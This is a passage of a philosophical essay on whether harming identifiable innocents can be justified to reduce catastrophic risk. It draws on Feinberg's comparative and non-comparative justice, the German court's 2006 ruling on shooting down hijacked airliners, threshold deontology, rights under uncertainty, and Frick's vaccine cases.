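# Non-comparative justice and the imposing of identifiable harms to reduce catastrophic risk

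## Comparative and non-comparative claims, and how risk enters them

A government can sometimes make a catastrophe that would strike millions of people slightly less likely by imposing a serious harm on a few people it can name. Philosophers ask whether those few have claims of justice that forbid it. Courts and health ministries have faced versions of this choice, and companies now face it when they decide whether to release a powerful AI system. Philosophical work on the question draws on ideas about both justice and risk. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, offered a useful distinction between comparative and non-comparative justice in his 1974 essay "Noncomparative Justice". The essay is about justice in general and gives no special attention to risk or catastrophe, so using the distinction to reach a verdict about these cases requires further premises, and people who accept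 the distinction can disagree about all of them.

### What a person is due

Feinberg started from the old formula that justice means giving each person his or her due. Sometimes what a person is due depends on how he or she stands to others, and sometimes it can be worked out without looking at anybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates the difference with a pie. If several people have a claim to the pie, John's rightful share depends on how many others there are and what rule governs the sharing. If someone has already promised John the whole pie, he can claim all of it, no matter how many other people are hungry.

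John's claim after the promise is non-comparative because it rests only on facts about the claimant, such as a right, a promise or innocence. A claim to a slice is comparative because its content depends on what others receive or can also claim. Comparative claims arise when someone has to divide a limited benefit or burden, or when a judge or official applies a general rule to many people. Feinberg thought that comparative justice always involves some form of equal treatment, which may be equal shares, proportional shares or equal opportunity, depending on the good. Comparative injustice consists in arbitrary discrimination. To assess a non-comparative claim, one measures each person against an objective standard rather than against other people.

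王 and 刘 (2019), in *比较性还是内在性*, a Chinese study of equality and desert, list the three forms that non-comparative injustice takes in Feinberg's essay: unfair punishment or reward, unfair grading of merit, and derogatory judgement. A court that convicts an innocent woman wrongs her even in a country that convicts every innocent person it arrests. An examiner grades merit unfairly by giving a first-rate essay a bare pass. A newspaper that falsely calls a man a thief wrongs him although it is not distributing anything, and it would treat him no better by slandering his neighbours as well.

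Feinberg did not use "non-comparative" to mean "absolute". *Giving Each Person Her Due* (Thomas 2012) quotes a passage in which he allows that information about other people may lead us to withhold what someone is due, but denies that it changes the due itself: "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due". The content of a non-comparative claim therefore stays fixed, while the decision whether to honour it remains open. For example, if John has a claim to a pie, he keeps that claim even if the pie goes to a starving child.

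*Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a reply to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, offers a practical test for whether a claim is comparative, which is to remove the relative disadvantage and see whether any complaint remains. Suppose a white applicant complains that a university rejected him and admitted a minority applicant with the same qualifications. If the university had rejected both, nothing would be left of his complaint, so it was comparative. The innocent prisoner's complaint is non-comparative because it would remain even if more innocent people were locked up.

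### Too few honours

Making others worse off can resolve a comparative complaint but never a non-comparative one, so a single decision can satisfy one kind of claim and violate the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an academic honour. To put numbers on it, suppose that five scholars deserve the honour about equally and the rules allow three awards. No available choice is just in both ways. Giving out three awards treats two scholars worse than their equals, while giving out none treats all five alike but gives each less than they deserve.

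The same structure appears with burdens instead of honours, although Feinberg did not discuss this application. Suppose a government needs to detain three hundred out of a thousand people, all of them innocent and in the same position. Those it picks can complain that it spared the rest. If the government responds by detaining all thousand, that complaint disappears, but seven hundred more innocent people lose their freedom.

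Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, gives comparative claims some weight in such contests, even when satisfying them means bringing someone down. He calls the non-comparative side of desert individualistic and the comparative side holistic. He imagines two equally virtuous people who are both less happy than they deserve, one much less happy than the other. Reducing the happier person to the other's level benefits nobody, and by the individualistic standard it only makes matters worse. Yet Hurka thinks many people will see it as an improvement in one respect, because it removes a disproportion. He concedes that other philosophers find this "plainly unacceptable".

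A similar argument has had practical force in American law. Opponents of the death penalty say that black murderers are more likely to receive it than white murderers who commit similar crimes, and that no discernible standard determines which murderers are sentenced to death. An abolitionist can make both claims while granting, for the sake of argument, that some murderers deserve death. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down the existing statutes, which had left the choice of sentence entirely to juries. Four years later it upheld revised statutes that required juries to find specific aggravating factors.

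Hurka thinks a theory needs both standards because each has gaps. The holistic standard does not apply to a person considered alone, and it ranks two equally virtuous people with one unit of pleasure each as high as the same two with a thousand each. The individualistic standard does not measure disproportion as such.

### Does giving everyone their due settle the comparison?

Levine and Pannier have proposed that non-comparative justice entails comparative justice. If they are right, an official who makes sure that each person gets what he or she is due does not need to make comparisons.

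*Distributive Justice* distinguishes full fairness, which requires that people get all that they are due, from comparative fairness, which requires only that everyone get the same proportion of what they are due. Full fairness implies comparative fairness. If *d* is what a person is due and *r* is what the person receives, then when *r* = *d* for everybody, *r*/*d* is 1 for everybody and the proportions match. The converse fails. An employer who pays every worker half the agreed wage satisfies comparative fairness, because every ratio is one half, but none of the workers gets all that they are due.

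So the entailment applies only when everyone gets exactly what they are due. If five scholars each deserve an honour and there are only three to give, the committee can award all three, which makes the ratios 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, or award none, which makes them all 0. Neither option makes every ratio 1, so the entailment cannot help the committee choose between them. Decisions about catastrophe are often like this, because someone will get less than they are due whatever is decided.

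The entailment also depends more than it seems to on the word "exactly". Hurka, who is criticizing a different argument, made by Samuel Scheffler, points out that nobody can believe a given crime deserves a precise number of years, months and days in prison. At best there is a range, say from one year to two, within which no sentence is less fitting than another. Two judges can then sentence two people for the same crime, one near the top of the range and one near the bottom, without either judge departing from what the offender deserves. Both offenders get a deserved sentence, but like cases have been treated differently, so there is still a comparative injustice of the kind the entailment was supposed to rule out.

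A defender could reply that each offender is also due a sentence consistent with other people's. But that claim depends on what others receive, so the reply saves the thesis by adding a comparative claim to the non-comparative premise. The difficulty is clearer with a pie that nobody has promised to anyone. If four people find it together and one takes it all, that person breaks no promise and violates no prior right, but the other three still have a good complaint.

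### Critics of the distinction

Other critics have challenged the distinction itself. Schramme (2014), in *Disadvantage and Equal Opportunity in Education*, finds Feinberg's basic formulation workable but notes that Feinberg also described the distinction in slightly different ways, some of which raise concerns. Schramme refers readers to Phillip Montague's "Comparative and Non-Comparative Justice" (1980) for those concerns, and to a 1993 paper by Joshua Hoffman that also offers a replacement theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Montague's paper as a critical response to Feinberg.

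According to 王 and 刘, Hoffman objects that every basic form of justice comes in both a comparative and a non-comparative type, so equality can't be filed under one heading and desert under the other. Punishment supports his view, since a sentence can be too harsh for the crime, and it can be harsher than the sentence someone else received for the same crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about desert, using the formula "A deserves X by virtue of P". X can be non-comparative, such as a living wage, or comparative, such as twice what B is getting. P can likewise be a feature A has regardless of other people, or a comparative one, such as having come top of the class. Only one of the four resulting combinations is non-comparative in both X and P. Feinberg himself granted that the two kinds often mix. The label therefore belongs on particular claims, because a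 whole case or branch of justice will usually contain claims of both kinds.

王 and 刘 go further and doubt that any standard is independent of other people. They argue that a rule presupposes a group to which it applies, and that what counts as merit depends on a community's judgement. This seems to confuse where a standard comes from with what one must know to apply it. The driving test is a social product, but the examiner need not know how the previous candidate drove. Schramme gives a similar answer to a related worry about disability. To find out whether something hindered a person, one compares the person's situation with a standard, which doesn't require a comparison with other people.

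### One person against five

The distinction bears on the debate John Taurek started in 1977 about whether a rescuer should save the greater number. A rescuer with a boat has time to reach one person on one island or five people on another, but not both islands. Taurek denied that the rescuer must go to the five, and recommended tossing a coin to give all six an equal chance. Thomas agrees that the rescuer need not go to the five but rejects the coin toss. On his account, equal chances would matter if this were a case of comparative justice. He thinks it is not, because the rescuer is not sharing out a good and no principle defines the people on the islands as a class; five of them merely happen to be in one place.

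Thomas contrasts this with a civil servant running a welfare programme who judges each application on its own merits and bankrupts the programme after the first thousand. She has not understood that her claimants are a class with comparative claims on a limited fund. Each of the six people in the rescue case has a non-comparative claim to be rescued, and a rescuer who leaves the one behind *solely* because she is alone denies her what she is due for an irrelevant reason.

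The argument is less secure than it looks. Thomas describes the wrong as discrimination and uses a comparison class of six to establish it. If the rescuer had stayed at home and saved nobody, there would be no discrimination, only an unmet claim to rescue. The charge of discrimination is therefore comparative by the test applied to the university applicant. The unmet claim is non-comparative, but each of the five has the same kind of claim. Thomas answers that a rescuer who is free to save either group at least acknowledges all six claims. But a rescuer who saves the five because they have five claims between them could also claim to acknowledge all six.

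John Broome, an economist and philosopher, considers fairness entirely comparative and accepts that "Saving no one would be the fairest thing to do", with a coin toss the next fairest. He thinks letting all six people die would still be wrong, but because of the loss of good rather than any unfairness. The case parallels the empty honours list. Some philosophers prefer a weighted lottery, which gives the five a better chance without guaranteeing their rescue. The abstract of a 2024 paper by Lukas Tank, Nils Wendler and Jan Peter Carstensen-Mainka, listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of Noncomparative Justice*, describes such lotteries as a balance between comparative and absolute fairness. Thomas thinks the lone islander should refuse the ticket, since it makes whether her claim is satisfied depend on the claims of others.

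The most important part of Thomas's paper for catastrophic risk is his concession that a "disaster clause" could override the one person's claim, and that it would be wrong overall to save her if a million innocent people would die as a result. Her claim persists even then, and leaves what he calls a moral remainder, a reason for regret that a bare rule of saving the greater number could not explain.

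### Claims under risk

Lowering a risk that everybody faces need not raise a question of justice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an official decides how much food to stockpile for a future emergency. People's interests converge and the only issue is how best to serve them, so justice gives way to other values. People have competing claims once the plan places a burden on someone in particular, and describing those claims requires some vocabulary beyond Feinberg's distinction.

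An identified person is someone the decision-maker can pick out, when making the decision, as the one who will bear the harm or receive the benefit. A statistical person is someone who will predictably suffer or gain, though nobody can yet say who it will be. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the contrast in 1968 and gave an example of each. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, a great many people will send small donations. But few will give money if Massachusetts hospitals deteriorate for want of a sales tax, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths.

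Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, reviews the evidence for this tendency. In one experiment, people gave more when the recipient had already been chosen than when the choice was still to be made, even though they knew they would never learn anything about the recipient. Żuradzki also makes finer distinctions than Schelling did. The victim's identity may become known afterwards, or it may stay unknown because nobody has the means to find out. In other cases there may be no fact to discover. A treatment for high blood pressure saves lives across a population, but perhaps no fact determines which patients would otherwise have died. Żuradzki reserves the word "statistical" for this last kind of case, though the broader sense is enough for most purposes.

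Schelling's examples both concern help, but the distinctions drawn so far apply to harming someone as well as to withholding a benefit. A doctor withholds a benefit from a patient who needs all that remains of a scarce drug if he gives it to five others instead, but harms that patient if he poisons him to free the drug. Żuradzki assumes that people are also more willing to harm unidentified innocents than identified ones, though this has less experimental support than the corresponding claim about helping. Broome observed a similar pattern in public works, where people object far less to a construction project that is nearly certain to kill some worker than to one that endangers a particular person.

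A claim against harm is usually non-comparative, because it depends only on the person being innocent and not having consented. Claims to benefits are more often comparative, but some are non-comparative, such as John's claim to the pie he was promised and a person's claim to treatment that an official has a legal duty to provide.

Risks can also be independent or shared. An independent risk affects each person separately, so in a large population it will almost certainly harm someone. An example is a medicine that fatally poisons one user in 100,000 and is taken by ten million people. A shared risk affects everyone together, as when a cracked dam above a town will drown either the whole valley or nobody. The medicine has statistical victims in the ordinary sense, whereas the dam will most likely have no victims, even though everyone at risk may be known by name.

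The two main ways of measuring a claim under risk are ex ante and ex post. On the ex ante view, a person's claim depends on their prospects before the outcome is known, with harm discounted by its probability, so each user of the medicine has only a very small complaint. On the ex post view, a claim depends on the harm that people will actually suffer, even if nobody yet knows who they are, so the complaint against the medicine is that of someone it kills.

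Contractualism, the theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, can take either form. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone on his or her own behalf. A principle that let a factory poison one neighbour's well to save its customers a few pennies would fail, because the neighbour could reject it and no single customer has a comparable reason to insist on it. Scanlon wrote of weighing such objections while "leaving aside the likelihood of one's actually falling into either of these two classes", meaning those who bear the burdens and those who enjoy the benefits. Readers have commonly taken this as an ex post position.

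Aggregation means adding up different people's claims so that many weaker ones can outweigh a stronger one, as when enough headaches would justify letting someone die. Partial aggregation allows this only if each weaker claim is serious enough relative to the stronger one, so many lost legs might outweigh a life, but no number of headaches could. Scanlon's theory doesn't allow aggregation, because it considers each person's objection separately. He still argued that a rescuer must save two strangers over one. If the rescuer could decide as though the second stranger were absent, that stranger could object that their life had made no difference. Tyler Doggett replies, and Thomas agrees, that it does make a difference, because a rescuer who goes to the pair has to save both.

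An example of Żuradzki's shows that whom we should save can depend on whether we assess claims ex ante or ex post, and on whether we aggregate them. Alice and four other women are in danger. If nobody acts, Alice will die and so will one of the four, though no one knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or whichever of the others would have died, but not both. On the ex post view, each option saves one life, so the two are tied. Ex ante, Alice faces certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-four chance of death, so Alice's claim is four times as strong as any other. The rescuer should therefore save Alice, unless the four weaker claims are added together, in which case they equal hers. Żuradzki examines several arguments for favouring people like Alice and finds none of them convincing.

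All five women have the same non-comparative claim to rescue, if they have one at all, so calling the claim non-comparative doesn't distinguish these answers. The label also doesn't determine how strong a claim is. John's claim to the promised pie is non-comparative and trivial, while a patient's claim to a fair chance at the last ventilator is comparative and may be a matter of life and death. Hurka partly addresses how to weigh non-comparative claims against each other by proposing that the evil of punishing an innocent person is always greater than the good of giving the same punishment to someone who deserves it. This ranks the two without making the innocent person's claim unlimited. Threshold deontology sets an explicit limit by holding that rights against harm give way when breaching them would avert a large enough harm, so an official who may not kill one person to save five might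 be permitted to do it to save a million. Whether a claim is comparative does not settle where that threshold lies.

Someone who accepts Feinberg's distinction could also take any of several views about how probability affects a claim. Suppose a man has a non-comparative claim against being killed, and a policy exposes him to a one-in-a-million chance of death. The policy might breach his claim in full if he dies and not at all if he lives. He might instead have a separate, much weaker claim against exposure to the danger, which the policy breaches whether or not he dies. Or his original claim might shrink with the odds, to a millionth of its usual strength.

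## Shooting down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground

An innocent person's claim to life is among the strongest non-comparative claims, and in January 2005 Germany enacted a law that allowed the state to override it. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft when the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. The provision did not exempt aircraft carrying passengers. Fighter pilots first had to try milder measures, such as forcing the aircraft to land or firing warning shots. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member deputising for the minister, could order the shooting.

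The law was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in January 2003, when an armed man seized a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he got a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once he had got his call.

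### What the court decided

Six people who often flew complained that the Act allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed and, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, declared section 14(3) void on two separate grounds.

One ground concerned the powers of the federal government. The German constitution, the Basic Law, lets the government send soldiers to help in a disaster, but doesn't let them use military weapons. If the disaster affects several federal states, the whole cabinet has to decide, whereas the Act would usually have left the decision to one minister. This ground was enough to void the provision completely, even for an aircraft carrying only hijackers.

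The other ground was the right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity. German law allows a statute to limit the right to life, but no statute may violate dignity. Passengers and crew on a hijacked aircraft are already helpless against the hijackers. The court reasoned that if the state shoots them down, it too treats them as "mere objects" in an operation to rescue other people.

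Hijackers differ because they created the danger and can end it at any time by giving up their plan. The court thought holding them to the consequences of their choices respects them as responsible people. The government could have shot down an aircraft carrying only attackers if it had had the necessary powers.

The court also rejected several arguments for treating the passengers like the attackers. It called the idea that people consent to this risk by boarding an aircraft "an entirely preposterous fiction". It refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon. It rejected the argument that they were going to die within minutes anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live. The state's duty to protect people on the ground did not justify shooting down the aircraft either, since the state may carry out that duty only by constitutional means.

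Some lawyers believe that citizens must, if necessary, sacrifice their lives to save the community and its legal order from destruction. The court did not decide whether such a duty exists, because the Act dealt with crimes and accidents that did not threaten the survival of the state. The question matters a good deal for larger catastrophes. The judges also declined to say how criminal law should treat a minister who ordered a plane shot down anyway.

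### Deciding on uncertain facts

A German pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, told the court that interceptor pilots can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft and see little of what is happening inside. It thought judgements about a hijacker's aims would usually remain speculative until the end. A cabin crew union added that messages must go from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation on board can change in seconds. The court accepted this evidence and also noted that passengers might do something that made shooting unnecessary. The fourth aircraft hijacked on 11 September crashed in Pennsylvania, possibly because passengers had intervened.

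These doubts strengthened the case against the law, but the argument from dignity doesn't depend on them. The court objected to authorising the deliberate killing of innocent people, and it gave no level of certainty at which the killing would become acceptable.

The court tolerated more uncertainty when only suspected attackers were on board. Someone who does not intend to crash can show it by turning away or landing, so the judges placed the risk of a mistake on the people flying the aircraft. They also considered people who might be killed by falling wreckage. According to the evidence, the air force should not shoot over a densely populated area if the debris was certain to hurt someone. The court left lesser risks to be decided case by case. People under the flight path are as innocent as passengers, yet the risk to them did not make the power to shoot unconstitutional. Unlike these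 statistical persons, the passengers are identified people whom the shot will almost certainly kill.

### Why equal treatment would not help

The passengers' claim is non-comparative in Feinberg's sense, although the judgment does not use his distinction. If the air force shot down one hijacked airliner and spared another in the same situation, shooting down the second as well would remove the inequality, but the passengers on the first would still have just as much reason to object to their own deaths.

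The people on the ground also have a non-comparative claim, because they are innocent and the court recognised that the state has a duty to protect each of them. Feinberg's distinction therefore can't explain why the court ruled in the passengers' favour. The court needed the further premise that the state may not protect some innocent people by killing others, which a defender of the law would dispute.

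A defender could also argue that the passengers have little to lose. For example, 150 passengers might have ten minutes to live, while 1,000 office workers have an average of forty years. If the strength of a claim depends on the length of life at stake, the passengers' claims add up to 25 hours, less than any one office worker stands to lose. The court rejected this way of measuring claims and doubted that anyone could reliably know the passengers had only ten minutes.

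### Convicting an innocent person to stop a riot

Moral philosophers have long discussed a similar case. A mob wants someone punished for a crime and will kill many people if nobody is. A judge can prevent the killings by convicting a man he knows is innocent. The man has the same kind of claim as the passengers. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that knowingly punishing someone for a crime he did not commit is always wrong, whatever the consequences.

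Convicting the innocent man is arguably worse than shooting down the airliner. He would live for decades if the judge spared him. A guilty verdict is also a public lie about him, so he suffers both a derogatory judgement and an unfair punishment, two of the injustices on Feinberg's list.

The most important difference is that the judge's plan works only if the man suffers, whereas shooting down the aircraft would work just as well if every passenger had escaped by parachute. According to the doctrine of double effect, intending harm is harder to justify than causing harm one only foresees. The court wrote that the state kills the passengers "as a means to save others", but on this doctrine their deaths are a side effect. The court's argument must then rest on the broader claim that the state decides the fate of people who cannot influence what happens to them. That seems a fair description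 of the wrong, but it could also condemn many other policies. For example, a government that diverts a flood from a city onto a farm whose owner cannot escape also decides the fate of someone helpless.

So a person could consistently allow shooting down the airliner and forbid the conviction. The victims in both cases have non-comparative claims, and the disagreement would be about whether it matters that death is intended in one case.

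### Thresholds

Anscombe's view would forbid the conviction even if the riot were going to kill a million people. Threshold deontology, associated with the legal philosopher Michael Moore, would lift the prohibition once enough lives were at stake. Killing one innocent person then becomes permissible or even mandatory, as Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) describes the view. Lazar and Graham argue in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* (2019) that such a killing is often permissible but not required. In such cases, a judge who refuses to convict does no wrong, even though the riot goes ahead.

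An obvious objection is that any limit is arbitrary. Suppose it is 500. If the riot will kill 499 people, the judge must let it happen, but if it will kill one more, he may have an innocent man hanged. It is hard to see how the 500th person could make such a difference. Hosein (2016), in *Deontology and Natural Hazards*, notes that the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule complained of the theory's "arbitrary flavor", and that Moore and Alexander raised the same objection in a joint encyclopedia article.

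A defender can reply that if a right has great but finite weight, some number of lives must outweigh it. The 500th person isn't special, any more than the last kilogram that tips a scale. This explains why there is a limit but not where it is, so the choice of 500 still needs a defence. The deserved punishments Hurka discussed also have no exact length, yet a life sentence for parking illegally is plainly too much. The limit on killing may likewise be a range of cases in which neither answer is clearly wrong. This seems a good reply to the charge that thresholds make no sense, though it is little help to an official whose case falls within the range.

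Hosein makes the rule more systematic by requiring the benefit to be some multiple of the harm. With a multiplier of 500, killing one person requires saving 500, and killing 100 requires saving 50,000. The alternative is to add a fixed amount to the harm. If that amount is 499, killing one person still requires saving 500, but killing 100 requires saving only 599, which seems far too few. Hosein prefers the multiplier because it fits people's judgements better.

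Experiments give this some support. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked online participants whether someone should carry out a plan that would kill some people to save others. Only 27% favoured killing 99 to save 100, while 48% favoured killing one to save two and 80% favoured killing one to save 100. Answers did not differ significantly between killing one to save two, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200. People therefore seem to respond more to the ratio than to the net number of lives saved. They also appear to accept killing to prevent much smaller losses than the catastrophes philosophers usually imagine, although what most people accept is at best weak evidence about what is right.

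### Do ten expected deaths count as ten deaths?

Threshold deontologists usually describe disasters that are certain to happen unless someone acts, but policies against catastrophe normally deal with disasters that probably won't happen. Suppose again that the limit is 500. If the judge is certain that a riot will kill 1,000 people unless he convicts the innocent man, he may convict. Now suppose the police put the chance of a riot at 1%. The expected number of deaths from a riot is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, but the innocent man will certainly hang if the judge convicts him.

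The answer depends on what the judge has to compare with the limit. He could use the expected number of deaths or the full size of the disaster if it happens. He could also count only those deaths that are nearly certain without his action. With the same limit of 500, these rules give different verdicts:

| What will happen if the judge does nothing | Expected deaths | Full size of the disaster | Nearly certain deaths only |
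|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people will certainly die | May convict | May convict | May convict |
| 10 people will certainly die | May not | May not | May not |
| 1% chance that 1,000 people die | May not | May convict | May not |
| 1% chance that 100,000 people die | May convict | May convict | May not |

Counting the full size of a disaster, however unlikely it is, can't be right, since it would let the judge hang someone to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a riot. Counting only nearly certain deaths is too strict. If "nearly certain" means a probability of at least 95%, then no one may kill an innocent person to remove a 90% chance of a million deaths, which is the kind of exception a theory with a threshold was supposed to allow.

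That makes expected deaths the natural choice, and an argument from repetition supports it. Suppose a hundred judges in separate cities each face an independent 1% chance of a riot that would kill 1,000 people. If each convicts an innocent man to prevent the riot, a hundred men die and on average 1,000 people are saved, which is the same ratio as killing one person to save ten for certain. Anyone who would accept that ratio when the deaths are certain has some reason to accept it here.

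The argument is less persuasive for a single decision about a shared risk, because there are no other cases to average over. Even with a hundred cities, the chance that none would have had a riot is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and in that case the deaths of all hundred men save nobody. With one city the chance is 99%. The innocent man could grant that ten certain deaths would justify killing him and still object that his death will most likely save nobody. On the ex ante view, his complaint is also a hundred times as strong as that of anyone the riot threatens, because he faces certain death and each of them faces a 1% chance of death. Their thousand weaker complaints are equivalent to ten deaths only if they are added together.

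A threshold measured in expected deaths is also very easy to reach when the possible disaster is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths is 8,000 expected deaths, well above the limit of 500. The threshold seemed to reserve killing for emergencies, but it would permit killing whenever somebody could plausibly argue that it would slightly reduce the risk of human extinction.

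Ryazanov and colleagues tested how people respond to this kind of uncertainty. Participants read about a missile that might hit a group of people, and about a rocket that would stop it but would certainly kill one bystander. The expected number of people saved was always five:

| Chance that the missile hits | People it would kill | Participants who would fire the rocket |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 93% |
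| 50% | 10 | 78% |
| 20% | 25 | 70% |
| 10% | 50 | 67% |
| 1% | 500 | 44% |

Most participants thus did not treat five expected deaths like five certain ones. But making the harm uncertain instead made no significant difference. Participants were about as willing to impose a 1% chance of death on 100 people as to kill one person for certain. One explanation the researchers offer is that people are cautious about uncertain gains, as they often are with money. If so, the pattern may be a bias rather than a moral insight. But it may also reflect the innocent man's objection, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

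A theory could build in the difference by giving an uncertain death less weight than its probability, so that ten expected deaths might count as four certain ones. The discount would need its own justification and would be open to the same charge of arbitrariness.

### When it is uncertain whether an act violates a right

Most of the philosophical literature on rights and uncertainty concerns a different problem from the riot example, in which the judge knows that the man is innocent and is unsure only whether the riot will happen. Jackson and Smith asked what to do when we do not know whether the person we would kill is innocent.

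Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) describes two skiers coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. Jackson and Smith assume that morality allows killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is causing the danger by accident. Nobody can tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

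An absolutist could forbid shooting whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that such a rule would abolish criminal punishment, because no court is ever completely certain of guilt. A prohibition that applies only when innocence is certain would hardly ever apply. The remaining option is to forbid shooting when the probability of innocence is above some cut-off between these extremes.

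Suppose the cut-off is a 5% chance of innocence, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is allowed. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden. It seems odd that two permissible acts, neither of which affects the other, should be wrong together.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the paradox disappears if the prohibition is based on what each individual can object to. Each skier can complain only about the risk to himself, which is 4% however many other people the shooter aims at. This is a natural way to understand a non-comparative claim, since what happens to the other skier does not affect it.

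Huemer responds with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save far more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If no individual may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death, the soldier has to choose the missile, because it exposes each resident of the ten cities to a risk of exactly 10%. This is a serious problem for any view on which only each person's prospects matter. A million innocent people with the same claim to life as anyone else are certain to die, even though the computer picks the city at random.

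Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to show that a cut-off need not be arbitrary. His main example is a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a football game. Breaking a promise is the worst result and keeping one is the best, with an enjoyable afternoon in between. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, then for any given result, painting is at least as likely as the game to turn out that well or better, and for some results it is more likely. Tarsney thinks choosing the game would then be irrational. Below 50%, this argument no longer rules out the game.

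Tarsney accepts that 50% is far too lenient for a judge deciding whether to punish someone who may be innocent, and he allows for stricter principles. In the case of the two skiers, he assesses each choice separately, so shooting both is permissible if shooting each is. But if the only options were to shoot both with one bullet or to shoot neither, shooting both would be a single choice with a 7.84% risk and would be forbidden. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

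Other philosophers apply decision theory to rights. Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological absolutism and risk* (2019) that even an absolutist can do this with orthodox expected utility theory. Huemer instead recommends giving up absolute prohibitions and multiplying the weight of a right by the probability that an act violates it. If killing an innocent person has a weight of 500 lives, killing someone who has a 2% chance of being innocent has a weight of ten lives. On this view, an air force may shoot down an aircraft with a 2% chance of having one innocent person on board if doing so would save more than ten people.

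Tarsney thinks this method gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Huemer would reply that rights keep their great importance and lose only their infinite weight. Under his method, the innocent man in the riot case also keeps a full-strength claim, because the judge knows that he is innocent. The method discounts a right when it is uncertain whether anyone will violate it, but does not by itself specify how to discount a benefit that will probably never arrive.

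## Choosing a vaccine that will kill some children

Health officials can be sure that a mass vaccination will harm someone, but unlike a judge who convicts an innocent man, they usually don't know whom. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) uses an imaginary epidemic to ask whether this ignorance matters morally. A virus will kill a million young children unless the government produces a vaccine. The government can produce only one kind, which every child will get.

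Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will still paralyse one leg of each child, who will need crutches for life. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection and dying. The children's outcomes are independent of each other. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by a shared genetic peculiarity. Frick calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 luckless and the 1,000 who die under Vaccine 3 doomed.

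The death toll is about the same under Vaccines 2 and 3. If a million children each face an independent 0.1% risk of death, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100, and the chance that no child dies is less than one in 10^434. Even so, Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. He would let a million children lose the use of a leg to save 1,000 whom doctors can name, but not to save about 1,000 whom nobody can name. He distinguishes between cases where "we know that someone will die" and cases where "there is someone whom we know will die".

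### One child at a time

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a critique of Frick, puts numbers on the argument for this ranking, assigning a value of 10 to full health, 8 to life with one paralysed leg, and 0 to death.

| Vaccine | Deaths | Expected well-being of each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 |
| 2 | About 1,000, nobody knows who | 9.99 |
| 3 | 1,000 known children | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for the other 1,000 |

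Suppose that only one child, Ann, has the virus, and her guardian cares only about her interests. Vaccine 1 gives her a value of 8. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so the guardian should choose it. The exact value of a leg hardly matters, because Vaccine 2 is better for her as long as life on crutches is worth less than 9.99.

In the full case, each of the million children is in Ann's position. Frick therefore treats the choice between Vaccines 1 and 2 as a million separate gambles, each in the interest of the child who takes it. If a child dies, the government can still tell the parents that it did what was best for their child, given what it knew at the time. It could not say that to any parent after choosing Vaccine 1.

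The argument doesn't work for Vaccine 3. A doomed child would get 0 from it and 8 from Vaccine 1, so no guardian of such a child would accept it. Since the children's interests now conflict, a contractualist has to compare their complaints one by one. Each doomed child loses 8 if the government chooses Vaccine 3, while each of the others loses only 2 if it chooses Vaccine 1. The contractualist sides with the children who have the stronger complaint, however many have the weaker one. A utilitarian, who compares totals, would rank Vaccine 1 last at 8 million and the other two equal at 9.99 million.

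### Someone will certainly die

Ex post contractualists object to the step from one child to a million. If only Ann takes Vaccine 2, probably nobody will die, but if a million children take it, some will die who could have lived with a paralysed leg. On Rüger's scale, each of them loses 8, the same as a doomed child loses under Vaccine 3. Nobody can complain of losing more than 2 under Vaccine 1, so the government should choose it over the other two.

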